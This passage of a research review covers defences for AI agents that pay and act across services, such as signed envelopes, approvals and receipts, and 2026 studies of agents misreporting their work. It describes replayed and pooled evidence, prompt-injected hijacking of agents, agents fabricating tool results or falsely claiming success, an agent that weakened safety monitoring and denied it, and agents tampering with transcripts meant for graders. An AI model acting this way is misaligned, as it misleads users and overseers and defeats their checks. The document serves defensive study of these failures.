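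Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, found the same weak point in another defence, which hides dangerous tools from an agent unless its task requires them. The defence uses each tool's description to determine what the tool does and how risky it is. A dangerous tool stayed hidden when the researchers only relabelled it as low-risk. When they also gave it false preconditions and effects, so that it looked like the quickest way to finish the task, the defence exposed it to the agent for every high-risk target they tested.

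Services could sign their descriptions as well as their answers. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) presents a prototype in which a gateway issues a signed credential for each tool. The credential contains an expiry date and a hash of the tool's description, so a proxy that altered the description would invalidate the credential. As with the balance, the recipient has to get the signer's key from somewhere other than the proxy.

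### Old envelopes

Sharma and colleagues don't mention a date, a task number or an intended recipient among the contents of an envelope.

Suppose Citi signs a balance of $1,200 in March, and the user then pays it down to $400. In April the user again asks the agent to pay a quarter of the balance if it is over $1,000, and the agent attaches the March envelope. The signature is genuine and the expression is `Citi.getBalance(USER_ID)` in both months, so Chase pays $300 when it should have paid nothing. In Burrows, Abadi and Needham's terms, Chase has learned only that Citi once said the balance was $1,200.

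The expression does prevent some replays. In *TRAP*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when a genuine, unaltered tool result turns up in the wrong task. In their example, an agent that is supposed to cancel order 2941 receives the status of order 1837 and cancels that order instead. Across eight models and three agent frameworks, replays from another task led to a wrong final state in 64.9% of trials on average. The rate was 1.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 96.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A shop using PAuth would have expected a call about order 2941, so it would have questioned the cancellation. But the expression would still match if the agent supplied last week's status of order 2941.

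Errors can occur even without an attacker. Zhi and colleagues cite a vulnerability in MCP's TypeScript software that could send correct responses to the wrong clients. In the settings they tested, software that checked whether each result was still valid for the current task removed the errors.

An agent can also combine genuine envelopes from different times. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls this evidence pooling. In his example, someone approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone approves the change again, then withdraws that second approval. A service that separately checks for a live approval and for a statement about the current version will find both, although the only live approval is for version 7.

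PAuth's headphones example seems open to the same problem. The user wants the headphones if they cost less than $150. On Monday the shop signs a price of $120, and the agent waits. By Friday the price has risen to $160, and the shop signs a cart total for that amount. The bank checks the condition against Monday's envelope and the amount against Friday's, and pays $160.

Sharma and colleagues say that services are responsible for atomicity (completing a group of steps as a unit, without changes in between) and for keeping sessions apart. This is reasonable for the price of the headphones, because the shop can hold a price for an hour or refuse an old one. It works less well for the Citi balance, because Chase has to decide whether to rely on the balance and can't tell how old it is unless Citi includes a date in the signed data. The two banks need a common format for that date, so the protocol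 should define one.

A sample permit in *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for combining agents' security controls, names the user, agent, task and intended recipient. It also includes a hash of the exact action, a nonce, an expiry time and a single-use flag. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* also ties its credentials to a task, a recipient and an expiry time, and adds a proof that the caller holds a private key. That check behaved correctly in all eight tests, which included a stolen credential and a replayed proof.

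If PAuth added a task number to its envelopes, the number would have to be new for every submission. A hash of the task's text wouldn't be enough, because the user may submit the same text in March and again in April.

An approval can go out of date before the agent acts on it. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which an approval didn't cover what the product did. In five of them, something had changed between the approval and the action. For example, OpenClaw would run an approved script even after someone had rewritten it. He proposes that the service check everything again when it makes the change, and require all the evidence to belong to a single approval. If two services are involved, the one that holds the approval issues a reservation that covers only that exact action, works once and expires. If the user withdraws the approval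 while a reservation is outstanding, the reservation remains valid until it expires.

### Paying twice

Each set of rules in PAuth records the tool, the expected operands, the conditions, and the names and earlier results that these refer to, but not how many times the agent may make the call. An agent that has paid Citi $300 could apparently repeat the call with the same envelope, and it would match again.

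Repeating a call at one service can also affect another. Suppose the shop's rules allow the agent to make a call that adds one pair of headphones to the cart. If the agent makes the call twice, the cart holds two pairs and totals $240. The bank's rules require each pair to cost less than $150 and the payment to equal the cart total. Both conditions are met, so the bank pays $240. Sharma and colleagues don't report testing this, and a real shop or bank might have its own protection against duplicates.

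An honest agent may also repeat a call. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who confirms one transfer of $500. The bank makes the transfer, but its reply gets lost, so the agent tries again. If the software issues a new single-use token for the second attempt, the user pays $1,000 even though neither token was used twice. The researchers ran 10,152 trials in which agents didn't know whether an action had succeeded, and the agents frequently repeated the call.

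To prevent this, Xu and colleagues keep a permanent record of what the user confirmed and how many times it may happen. A payment goes through three stages:

1. **Issued.** The record is created once for each confirmation, and later requests return the same record.
2. **Prepared.** Just before the payment, the software reserves the one permitted use. If two requests arrive together, only one succeeds.
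3. **Committed.** The bank confirms the payment, and the software closes the record.

Each attempt carries the same identifying key, so a bank that recognizes the key returns the earlier result instead of paying again. The protection was the same whether the agent carried a signed description of the permission or the server kept everything, because it comes from the bank's record of earlier attempts, which no field in a message can replace.

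Chase could keep such a record itself, since it already has the signed task and a slice for each payment. It would set the limit to two if the user had asked for two payments of $50 to Bob. It would also need a rule for when a task ends. Sharma and colleagues say that no permission remains after a task ends, but an agent that hasn't sent the $300 could keep the task open for months unless the task expires.

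Chase must take the same care when it asks the user about a call that didn't match. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) audited how agent runtimes handle approvals. In the eight cases where it could measure whether an approval was tied to the exact action, three passed, one passed partly and four failed. In five cases, an approval took effect twice if somebody restored the run to an earlier state, because the approval had no nonce or expiry time of its own.

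### A task written by the agent

When the agent rewrites a vague task for the user to confirm, it can supply an operand itself. Suppose the user says "pay Bob what I owe him", the debt is $58, and a hijacked agent writes "Pay Bob $85". Unless the user notices the error before signing, $85 becomes a constant in the task. Chase will then require exactly $85 and won't look for an envelope, because no service computed the number.

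Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, studies a related problem in coding agents. Many of them ask the user to approve a command but write the description of the command themselves. A hijacked agent can describe something harmless and run something else. Weng defines a property called Consent Integrity, which has four conditions:

1. Trusted software, and not the agent, produces the description from the real action.
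2. The description includes everything relevant to security.
3. The agent can't draw on the approval screen or answer for the user.
4. The approval applies only to the action described.

PAuth does fairly well by this standard. The services translate the same text that the user confirms, so the agent can't show one task and submit another. The authentic screen meets the third condition, much as the trusted surface does in AP2. But PAuth achieves this by using the agent's description as the instruction, so the services will follow the description even when it is wrong.

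Weng deliberately leaves out whether people understand what they are shown. Surapani and colleagues similarly write in their review that a signature can prove that the holder of a key approved something, but that proving the person understood and intended the particular effect is an open problem.

The agent could reduce the burden on the user by leaving values out of the rewritten task. For example, "Pay Bob the total of his invoice of 3 May" refers to a number that the invoicing service can sign. The user would then have to check that this is the right invoice, which is easier than remembering whether the amount was $58 or $85. Sharma and colleagues don't suggest this, but their slices could express it.

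Account numbers raise the same difficulty. In a slice, `CITI_ID` stands for a string of digits, which Sharma and colleagues say accompanies the task as "auxiliary data". They don't say whether the user's signature covers those digits. If it doesn't, the agent could substitute another account number. If it does, the agent can't change the number after the user signs, but the user may have to recognize it.

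A bank could help by displaying the account holder's name. That is a much easier translation than the one Weng attempted, which was to work out what a computer command would do. His prototype let 10.0% of 1,330 known abuses of ordinary programs through without a warning and marked 87.0% of 28,798 ordinary commands as impossible to inspect.

### Misreadings that lead to a wrong payment

Sharma and colleagues rely on default denial so that translation errors lead to unnecessary questions instead of wrong payments. They estimate that the probability of either outcome is near zero.

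One of the programs Sharma and colleagues print, for the user who has moved house, seems to contain a harmless error. It looks for a standing order that already pays the new landlord. If the existing order pays the old landlord, as the request suggests, the program will find nothing, and the bank will question an honest agent that updates the right order. They report no unnecessary questions in these tests, so some detail of the test data may make the lookup work.

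But their argument treats errors as random, and language models tend to make plausible errors. A credit card can have a statement balance and a current balance. If the user means the statement balance, but the agent and Chase's model both use the current balance, their results will match and Chase will pay the wrong amount without questioning it. This could happen even if the agent and Chase use different models.

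A hijacked agent can also look for clues to what error Chase has made. It has the text of the task, so it can give that text to several popular models and see how they read it. If one of the readings suits the attacker, the agent can try it. A wrong guess only leads to a question for the user, who might say yes.

A more serious case is a program that is correct as far as it goes but selects its data too loosely. The instructions that Sharma and colleagues give to the translating model say that when a search has already filtered the results, the program should simply take the first one. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the plumber's invoice, through an invoicing service that accepts invoices from anybody. The program might be:

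```
invoices = billing.search("plumber")
invoice = first(invoices, predicate=lambda i: True)
bank.send_money(invoice.account, invoice.total, "Invoice", DATE)
```

If a stranger sends an invoice headed "plumber", it may come first in the list. The invoicing service then signs a record of the invoice it received, the bank finds that the account and total match, and the stranger gets paid. This can happen without anyone hijacking the agent or any service lying. The invoicing service can vouch for which invoices have arrived, but not for whether the user owes the money. In 2011, PayPal likewise told shops accurately how much a shopper had paid, but the shopper had chosen the amount.

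Default denial doesn't stop this payment, because it matches the rules. The user could prevent it by naming the plumber's account in the task, and a translator could refuse to take the first result from a list that strangers can add to. Either measure would make some ordinary requests less convenient.

### An authority that lies

The design assumes that Citi won't lie about a Citi balance, but in the running example Citi also receives the payment. If Citi signs a balance of $12,000 when the user owes $1,200, every check will pass and Chase will pay Citi $3,000.

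Sharma and colleagues would have this settled as a business dispute, and a company can send a false bill to anyone. But people who pay a bill themselves usually see the total first, and PAuth is designed so that users don't need to. A user can restore some protection by adding a limit, such as "but no more than $400". Chase would turn this into another condition and question the $3,000.

A service can also mislead by leaving something out. In the shopping task with the $80 budget, the shop could omit its cheapest item from the list it returns. The shop's signature on the list would still be valid, and the payment would be for the cheapest item left on it.

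Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, examine what one organization can learn from another's signed records. They separate several questions that a single signature can seem to answer. A signature can show who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true, complete, or enough evidence for a particular decision. It also doesn't determine the legal consequences.

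They also say that when one organization has to rely on another, the organization being relied on shouldn't have sole control over both the claim and the evidence for it. In PAuth, Citi controls both. Anyone else can check a balance only by comparing it with other records, such as the user's receipts or last month's statement.

The envelope would be useful in a dispute. If the user's statement shows $1,200 and the envelope shows $12,000, Citi will find it hard to explain the number it signed. But this requires Chase to have kept the envelope and the user to have some way to challenge the payment. Li and Xia propose that organizations keep each party's signed account, including accounts that conflict, along with records of any challenge and how it was resolved. If checking the records doesn't settle the dispute, a person or institution that both sides recognize has to decide. Li and Xia haven't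 built or tested this design.

### What 634 stopped calls can show

Sharma and colleagues report that PAuth stopped all 634 adversarial calls in their tests. If the calls had been independent random draws from the attacks that PAuth will face, this would be strong evidence that its failure rate is not much above half a percent. If each attack has a probability p of getting through, the chance that all 634 fail is (1 − p)⁶³⁴, which is 5% when p is about 0.47%.

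The calls weren't independent, though, because they came from 100 tasks and all the calls for a task depend on the same translation. Counting tasks instead of calls raises the bound to about 3%. The shopping suite, which tests values that pass between services, accounts for 104 of the calls but has only five tasks. Five successes out of five are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45% at the same level of confidence.

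The researchers also chose the calls and tasks rather than sampling them at random, and they reworded some of the tasks. These percentages are therefore only a guide to how much the number 634 could mean, not estimates of how often PAuth would fail in use.

The tests also did not cover most of the tampering argument. The AgentDojo version runs on a single computer and keeps the envelopes in shared memory, so the agent never carried a signed envelope that it could alter, replace or save for later. Sharma and colleagues also built a version in which separate services exchange signed envelopes, but *PAuth* presents it as a demonstration with invented data and reports no attacks on it.

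Testing a design against a fixed list of attacks can only show that it resists those attacks. Iyer and Suresh Babu instead had a program try every combination of changes to the tool descriptions that their model allowed. The search broke an early version of their defence, which checked who had signed a description but not whether its contents had changed. It found no way past the finished version. A similar search against PAuth would need to include old envelopes, repeated calls, substituted keys and false tool descriptions, none of which is among the attacks Sharma and colleagues describe.

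## Experiments on how often agents misreport, 2026

Sharma and colleagues forced their agents to make the 634 harmful calls, so their results don't show how often an agent would misreport on its own. Other researchers measured this in 2026, in experiments where nobody was trying to hijack the agents. They gave the agents ordinary tasks, sometimes with faulty tools, and compared the agents' reports with a record of what had happened, such as a log of tool calls or the contents of a database.

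### Results from tools that never ran

An agent can report a tool's result without having called the tool. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (April 2026, since revised), Gurram tested 13 models from 2025 or earlier, mostly on simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. A run counted as fabricated if the agent had received no output from any tool but still stated a result or claimed to have done something, such as booking an appointment.

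Misreporting rates ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. They are lower bounds, because Gurram's rule caught only 66% to 73% of the cases that a judging model flagged. The Hermes figure is harder to check than most, because Gurram kept no detailed logs for the four open-weight models.

Much of the fabrication came from the runtime, which was designed for models that write a tool call, wait for the result and then write a line beginning "Final Answer". Some models wrote the call and the answer together. The runtime then accepted the answer and ended the episode without running the tool, so the answer contained the model's prediction of the tool's output. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model called no tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of its runs with this runtime, but in 93.5% when it used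 its built-in format for tool calls. Developers can remove much of the problem by making the model stop as soon as it writes a call.

A service that requires signed values would reject all of these results, since a tool that never ran can't have signed anything.

Gurram also studied agents that call the right tool with a wrong argument. After the agent had written its first call, the test software replaced one argument with a plausible wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London. When the altered call ran without an error, 71.0% of final answers were wrong, compared with 26.3% for the same tasks without the change. It was rare for an agent to notice the mistake and redo the call. A signature on the temperature alone wouldn't reveal this error, because the tool did return that number. A PAuth envelope would reveal it, because its expression includes the city.

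### Values that a failed tool didn't return

Suppose an agent asks a tool for an account balance and the tool returns "#Zx!!" with the status "ok". An honest agent reports that it couldn't read the balance. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) counted three other responses as dishonest: inventing a balance, passing on "#Zx!!" as the balance, and falsely claiming that the agent isn't allowed to look up balances.

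The researchers planted every failure themselves, so they knew no correct answer was available. A judging model labelled the responses. In the main experiment, published in September, the researchers put 688 questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Between 10% and 25% of its responses were dishonest, depending on the prompt.

How often the agent was dishonest depended mostly on whether the tool's response fields showed the failure. With the researchers' own prompt, the agent was never dishonest after a server error or a timeout that the tool had marked as an error. When the tool reported success but had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of responses were dishonest.

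None of the nine agent-building toolkits that the researchers examined told the model what to do when a tool fails. The researchers added a short instruction to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. They describe it as a single sentence, though it is closer to a paragraph. It worked best with their own prompt:

| Prompt | Dishonest responses before | After |
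|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.4% | 3.6% |
| smolagents | 12.1% | 5.8% |
| CrewAI (half of the subject areas) | 28.3% | 6.1% |

The tool had failed in every question, so these results don't show whether the instruction also makes an agent reject good data. The judging model came from the same family as the agent, and one person checked only 30 of its labels.

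Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents longer tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. For 2,100 runs with a planned fault, they used a judging model to grade the agents' answers against the known correct ones.

| Agent's model | Fabricated | Correct | Reported no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
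| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

A "fabricated" answer here is any wrong or unsupported answer that the agent stated as fact. In one run, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because the tool had returned only half the rows, which the agent added up correctly. Agents gave fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs with incomplete data of this kind, compared with 15.3% of runs in which the system denied them permission to read a file.

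The agents seldom questioned incomplete or garbled data. In 91% of the runs with such data, they repeated the affected call at most once. When the agents had to answer without reasoning first, the overall fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, which combines a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with ordinary code:

1. Once an error has appeared, the stronger model reviews each of the agent's steps and can send it a correction.
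2. When the agent submits an answer, code checks whether any of the main values in it appear in a tool's output.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation from the rows that the agent retrieved.
4. If the answer passes, the stronger model checks that it addresses the question asked.

If the monitor flags an answer, the agent can revise it once. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and the share of correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. But on incomplete data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor relies on error messages, and a shortened list doesn't produce one. Recomputing the total from the same half of the rows also gives $32,000.

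A signature would help with the $32,000 only if the list was cut short after the database signed it, because the signature would then fail to verify. If the database itself returned half the rows, it would sign that half, and the recipient would also need another signed statement, such as the number of rows in the full table.

### Work that the agent reports as finished

An agent may also claim to have completed an action when it has not. For example, it may tell an airline customer that it has changed a booking and refunded $686 when the airline's database contains no such change. Advani (2026) calls this false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. The study, published in June, used existing records from two benchmarks that check the state of a database or app after each run.

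Tau2-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Advani examined 9,876 runs of it by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed 1,730 tasks and falsely claimed success in 616 of them, which is 36% of the failures and 6% of all runs. The share of failures that a model claimed as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. Advani identified the claims by searching for set phrases in the agent's last message. Human labels agreed with the search in 91.5% of the 200 cases checked.

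The other benchmark is AppWorld, in which agents use simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. An agent can record "success" or "fail" in a database when it finishes, so Advani didn't have to interpret its wording. Agents recorded success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs, or 75.8%. This figure excludes runs in which the agent recorded nothing and two agent designs that always record success. It also comes from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

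Newer models misreport too. In September 2026, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok-4.6, in 1,140 runs for *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked the agents to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service, and to explain what their review had covered. Every set was small enough for each model to read at once.

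The researchers compared these explanations with transcripts of the agents' tool calls. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line found in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. A judging model then compared the unread files with the agent's report. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files. In total, 80.4% of the incomplete runs produced misleading reports, which is the study's headline figure. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

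Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. A log of file accesses would expose these false claims, but it wouldn't show whether an agent had reviewed the files well.

These rates probably overstate how often agents overclaim in everyday work. The study has only five scenarios, and the researchers made them demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

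### Checking a report by reading it

A person or another model reading an agent's reports may miss false ones. Three people labelled 100 of Gurram's runs as correct or incorrect, using only a description of each task. In eight cases, at least two of them accepted a plausible answer from an agent that hadn't run any tool.

Advani tested how well five judging models, using several prompts, could separate false successes from real ones on tau2-bench. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even when the prompt included the full task specification. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple statistical classifier scored about 0.83, but when it flagged a tenth of the runs for human review, half of the flagged runs were false alarms.

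Kaynar and colleagues had a similar problem with an early monitor that only asked a model whether an answer was fabricated. The monitor rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones, so the later version looks for the answer's values in the tools' output.

An independent check may also discourage false claims. In tau2-bench's telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state of the device, agents falsely claimed success in 3% of failures. In the airline and shop tasks, where only the agent can change the records, they did so in 45% to 48% of failures. Advani treats this effect as a hypothesis because the evidence comes from one telecoms test with 15 false claims of success, and the tasks differ in other ways.

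### Why the rates can't be pooled

The studies count different things and divide them by different totals:

| What counted as misreporting | Rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a result when no tool had returned one | 0% to 42.5%, by model | All runs |
| Giving a value or a false excuse after a tool failed | 10% to 25%, by prompt | Questions with a failed tool |
| Stating a wrong or unsupported answer | 6% to 26%, by model | Runs with a planned fault |
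| Claiming success on AppWorld | 75.8% | Failures with a recorded outcome |
| Claiming success on tau2-bench | 36% | All failures |
| Claiming a complete review or not mentioning a gap | 80.4% | Reviews with an unread file |

An average of these figures wouldn't describe any real agent. An agent that failed once in a thousand tasks and reported success that one time would have a false-success rate of 100% by Advani's measure. Using a larger total can also make a rate look smaller. For example, the 80.4% of incomplete reviews is 55% of all reviews.

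To estimate how often an agent misreports in daily use, a company would also need to know how often its tools fail in each way. Sethi and colleagues gave eight kinds of failure equal weight, but in a real system timeouts may be much more common than corrupted values, and their agent almost never misreported a timeout.

### What developers have disclosed

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two tests of misreporting. The new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception", and the earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool".

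In October, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of an agent that had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents (agents it delegates work to) without verifying them. In their own tests, agents opened more of the files when they were required to delegate. But when a review was still incomplete, the report was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

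### If agents become more honest

Better prompts and training may reduce misreporting without making attestation unnecessary. Several of the causes above are faults that developers can fix, such as a runtime that stops too early or a tool that reports success when it has failed. Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest responses to 0.9% without retraining the model. GPT-4o never fabricated a result in Gurram's tests, although 50 runs are too few to rule out a fabrication rate of several percent.

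Other causes are harder to remove. An agent can't report a problem it hasn't noticed. When Kaynar and colleagues told their agents never to invent a value, the fabrication rate fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but rose from 38% to 40% on incomplete data.

Training has had mixed results too. OpenAI found that its o3 model made false claims about its actions, and attributed this to training that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that work and found that 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. The training may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how the models would have behaved without it.

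Even if developers reduced misreporting to one case in a thousand, a bank still couldn't rely on an agent's report of a balance, because that rate would describe agents that nobody was attacking. A security argument has to cover the worst case. An attacker can plant an instruction in an email to cause a false report, and can repeat the attempt with thousands of agents. The instruction can also tell the agent to write `retrieval_status: OK`. A dishonest owner can bypass the model entirely and write a program that sends the bank any balance the owner likes.

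Even a transcript can be unreliable if the agent can alter it. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Smyth and colleagues, some of the agents expected a grader to read their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

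More honest agents would still be useful to a bank that requires signed values. An agent that notices it has no valid balance can fetch one before asking for a payment, so the bank refuses fewer requests and questions fewer users.

A low error rate is enough when the person who relies on the report also runs the agent, outsiders can't influence what the agent reads, and mistakes are easy to correct. For example, a software team might ask its own agent to turn a list of unfinished work into a draft plan, which the team will discuss anyway. If a missed file would be a serious problem, as in a security review, the team can compare the agent's report with the runtime's log. The team doesn't need signatures for this as long as the agent can't edit the log.

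A shop might let an agent answer staff questions about stock from the shop's database. If the agent also reads suppliers' emails, a low error rate is no longer enough, because a supplier could plant text in an email that makes the agent report low stock and prompt a new order. The shop's ordering system should read the stock level directly from the database or check a signed receipt for the agent's query.

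## Receipts and proof-carrying messages, 2026

Agents report values, but they also report events, such as tests passing, Alice approving a refund, or an email being sent. A bank can check a division by redoing it, but it can't recompute whether Alice approved the refund. Someone who observed the event has to record it, and anyone who later hears about it from an agent needs to see that record and judge whether it supports what the agent said.

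Several designs from 2026 use receipts, which are signed records that a particular tool call took place and returned a particular result. The designs differ mainly in who signs the receipts.

### Checking an assistant's answer against its tool calls

NABAOS, which Basu (2026) presented in March in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, is a runtime that looks for false statements in an assistant's answers. Suppose a user asks for messages from Alice, and there are three:

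1. The model requests an email search. The runtime runs the search and writes a receipt. This contains an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, a few extracted facts (such as the sender and subject), the time and the duration.
2. The runtime adds a message authentication code (MAC), using a secret key that the model never sees.
3. The model receives the emails and the receipt's identifier. It writes its answer and appends a list of its factual claims, with the receipt that each one relies on.
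4. Ordinary code looks up each receipt and compares it with the claim. If the model wrote "five emails", the count doesn't match. If it cited a receipt that doesn't exist, the call never happened.
5. The user sees the answer with a label showing how well the receipts support it.

The model also has to classify each claim, for example as tool output, an inference or a statement that a search found nothing. The categories come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that distinguishes sources of knowledge. NABAOS labels a claim such as "Alice seems worried about the deadline" as an inference, because code can confirm that Alice sent emails but not that she is worried.

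This classification relies on the model's cooperation. Claude supplied the list in about 92% of responses and open-weight models in about 85%. NABAOS treats an answer without a list as unsupported. A dishonest model could label its guesses as tool output, but it couldn't invent a valid receipt.

Basu tested NABAOS on 1,200 answers with a planted error and 600 without one, in four languages:

| Planted error | Detected |
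|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference stated as fact | 82.3% |
| A web source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

NABAOS wrongly flagged 4% of correct answers and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six groups are the same size and their rates average 87%. The errors were simple edits to correct answers, such as changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", and real mistakes may be harder to detect.

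The paper's printed MAC formula leaves out the result count and the extracted facts, although the paper says that changing the count would invalidate the receipt. If the software follows the formula, someone who can edit stored receipts could change the result count from three to five without detection. Adding both fields to the formula would fix this.

NABAOS's receipts are of little use to an outside bank, because anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) objects that the runtime is on the agent's side, so its receipts can't protect anyone from a dishonest operator. That isn't a problem for users who run their own assistants and only want to catch the model's mistakes.

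### Moving the signer away from the agent

Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, moves the signing key into a separate program. This program is a proxy that sits between the agent and its MCP tools, and signs a receipt for every call with a private key. Anyone with the public key can check the receipts, which distinguish four outcomes:

| What happened | Tool ran | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The call finished normally | Yes | Yes |
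| The tool reported an error | Yes | No |
| The server rejected the request, for example because of an invalid argument | No | No |
| The server crashed during the call | Yes | No |

A small language model then searches the agent's reply for sentences that claim a completed action, such as "I've deleted config.json". For each claim, code looks for a receipt from the same turn that shows a successful call of that kind on that file.

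The proxy correctly classified all 40 calls in a test with planted faults. The system made more mistakes when interpreting the agent's prose. In 60 live runs, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 honest replies. Seven of these false alarms came from sentences that admitted a failure, such as "attempted X, but failed". The system's accuracy was 93.2% on an earlier set of 250 replies, but 100 of those came from chats without tools, so there were no receipts to match.

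If the agent's owner also runs the proxy, an outsider still has to trust the owner. *Hearsay* (2026), a set of criteria for auditing agent runtimes, doesn't count a record as independently checkable if the runtime alone writes and signs it. It requires a second writer or something outside the runtime to check the record against.

The tool service can be that other party. *Cryptographic Attestation of Tool Responses for Gating Autonomous Agent Actions* (2026), an anonymous technical disclosure, describes how services can sign receipts for their responses, and how other services can require those receipts before acting. When an agent pays for an $80 cart, the shop signs hashes of the agent's request and the shop's response, together with the caller's identity, the time and a nonce. The agent attaches this receipt to its payment request. The bank refuses to pay if the receipt is missing, old,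 already used or for a different cart. It can also require receipts from several services.

The bank must mark the nonce as used before it acts, or two simultaneous requests could both succeed, as can happen with the payment tokens in AP2's sample code. In *ZeroGate* (2026), the client rebuilds the action from the final request before sending it. The gate then verifies the signed authorization and the nonce, and saves the used nonce and its own receipt before returning a result.

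In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service that an agent calls also signs a receipt, but for the agent's owner instead of another service. The service encrypts each receipt so that only the owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. The owner can later compare the receipts with the agent's own account of its work. An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, and the log's operator could withhold some receipts. Figuera says that no services currently use Sello, because they have no reason to issue receipts for other people's agents.

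| Design | Who signs | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| NABAOS | The agent's runtime | Anyone with the secret key |
| Epistemic Guard | A proxy beside the agent | Anyone with the proxy's public key |
| Receipt-gated actions | The tool service | Any service with the tool service's public key |
| Sello | The called service | The agent's owner |

A receipt can still record a false answer. If a tool server falsely reports that it sent an email, Epistemic Guard will sign a valid receipt for that report.

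### A $120 refund on order 81

Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), dates from October 2026. It doesn't need the called services to cooperate. A separate signing service, which he calls the attesting signer, records what an agent does, and the agent attaches the relevant records to its messages. Suppose agent A wants agent B to refund $120 on order 81:

1. A asks for permission by calling a tool named `pcm.grant`. The call sets out the terms: refunds of up to $200 on order 81, for one hour, which A can't pass on to another agent.
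2. The signer records the call, asks Alice and records her answer. These records go into an append-only log that A cannot write to.
3. The signer issues a signed grant with exactly the terms that Alice approved.
4. A writes its message to B. It contains the request for $120, the claim that Alice approved the grant, the grant itself and the three log records that support the claim. Each record comes with the hashes that prove it is in the log.
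5. The signer makes sure that the message names A as the sender, adds the time and a nonce, and signs everything. It doesn't check whether A's claims are true.
6. B checks the signatures, the nonce, the grant and the records. It needs only the signer's public key for this and doesn't have to contact anyone. Everything matches, so B accepts the message.

Ghosh's demonstration then varies the request:

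| What A does | Result |
|---|---|
| Adds "the refund tests passed" without evidence | B accepts the message but marks the claim as unproven |
| Changes the hash of one record | B rejects the message |
| Asks for $500 | B rejects the message, because the grant allows at most $200 |
| Asks the signer to sign a message as B | The signer refuses |

A message with one claim is typically 4 to 6 kilobytes, and checking a message takes about a millisecond. An honest agent also has to wait about a second for the signer to issue a signed root hash that covers its latest records.

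### Reported and recorded results

The log contains two kinds of tool result. If A runs the tests itself and tells the signer that they passed, the signer marks the result T1, meaning it is only the agent's report. If a separate program (an "executor") runs the tests and reports the result over its own connection, the signer marks it T2. The signer chooses the mark based on the identity of the program that sent the result, so A can't change the mark by writing "T2" in its own report.

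The current version of PCM supports four claims:

| Claim | Evidence that proves it |
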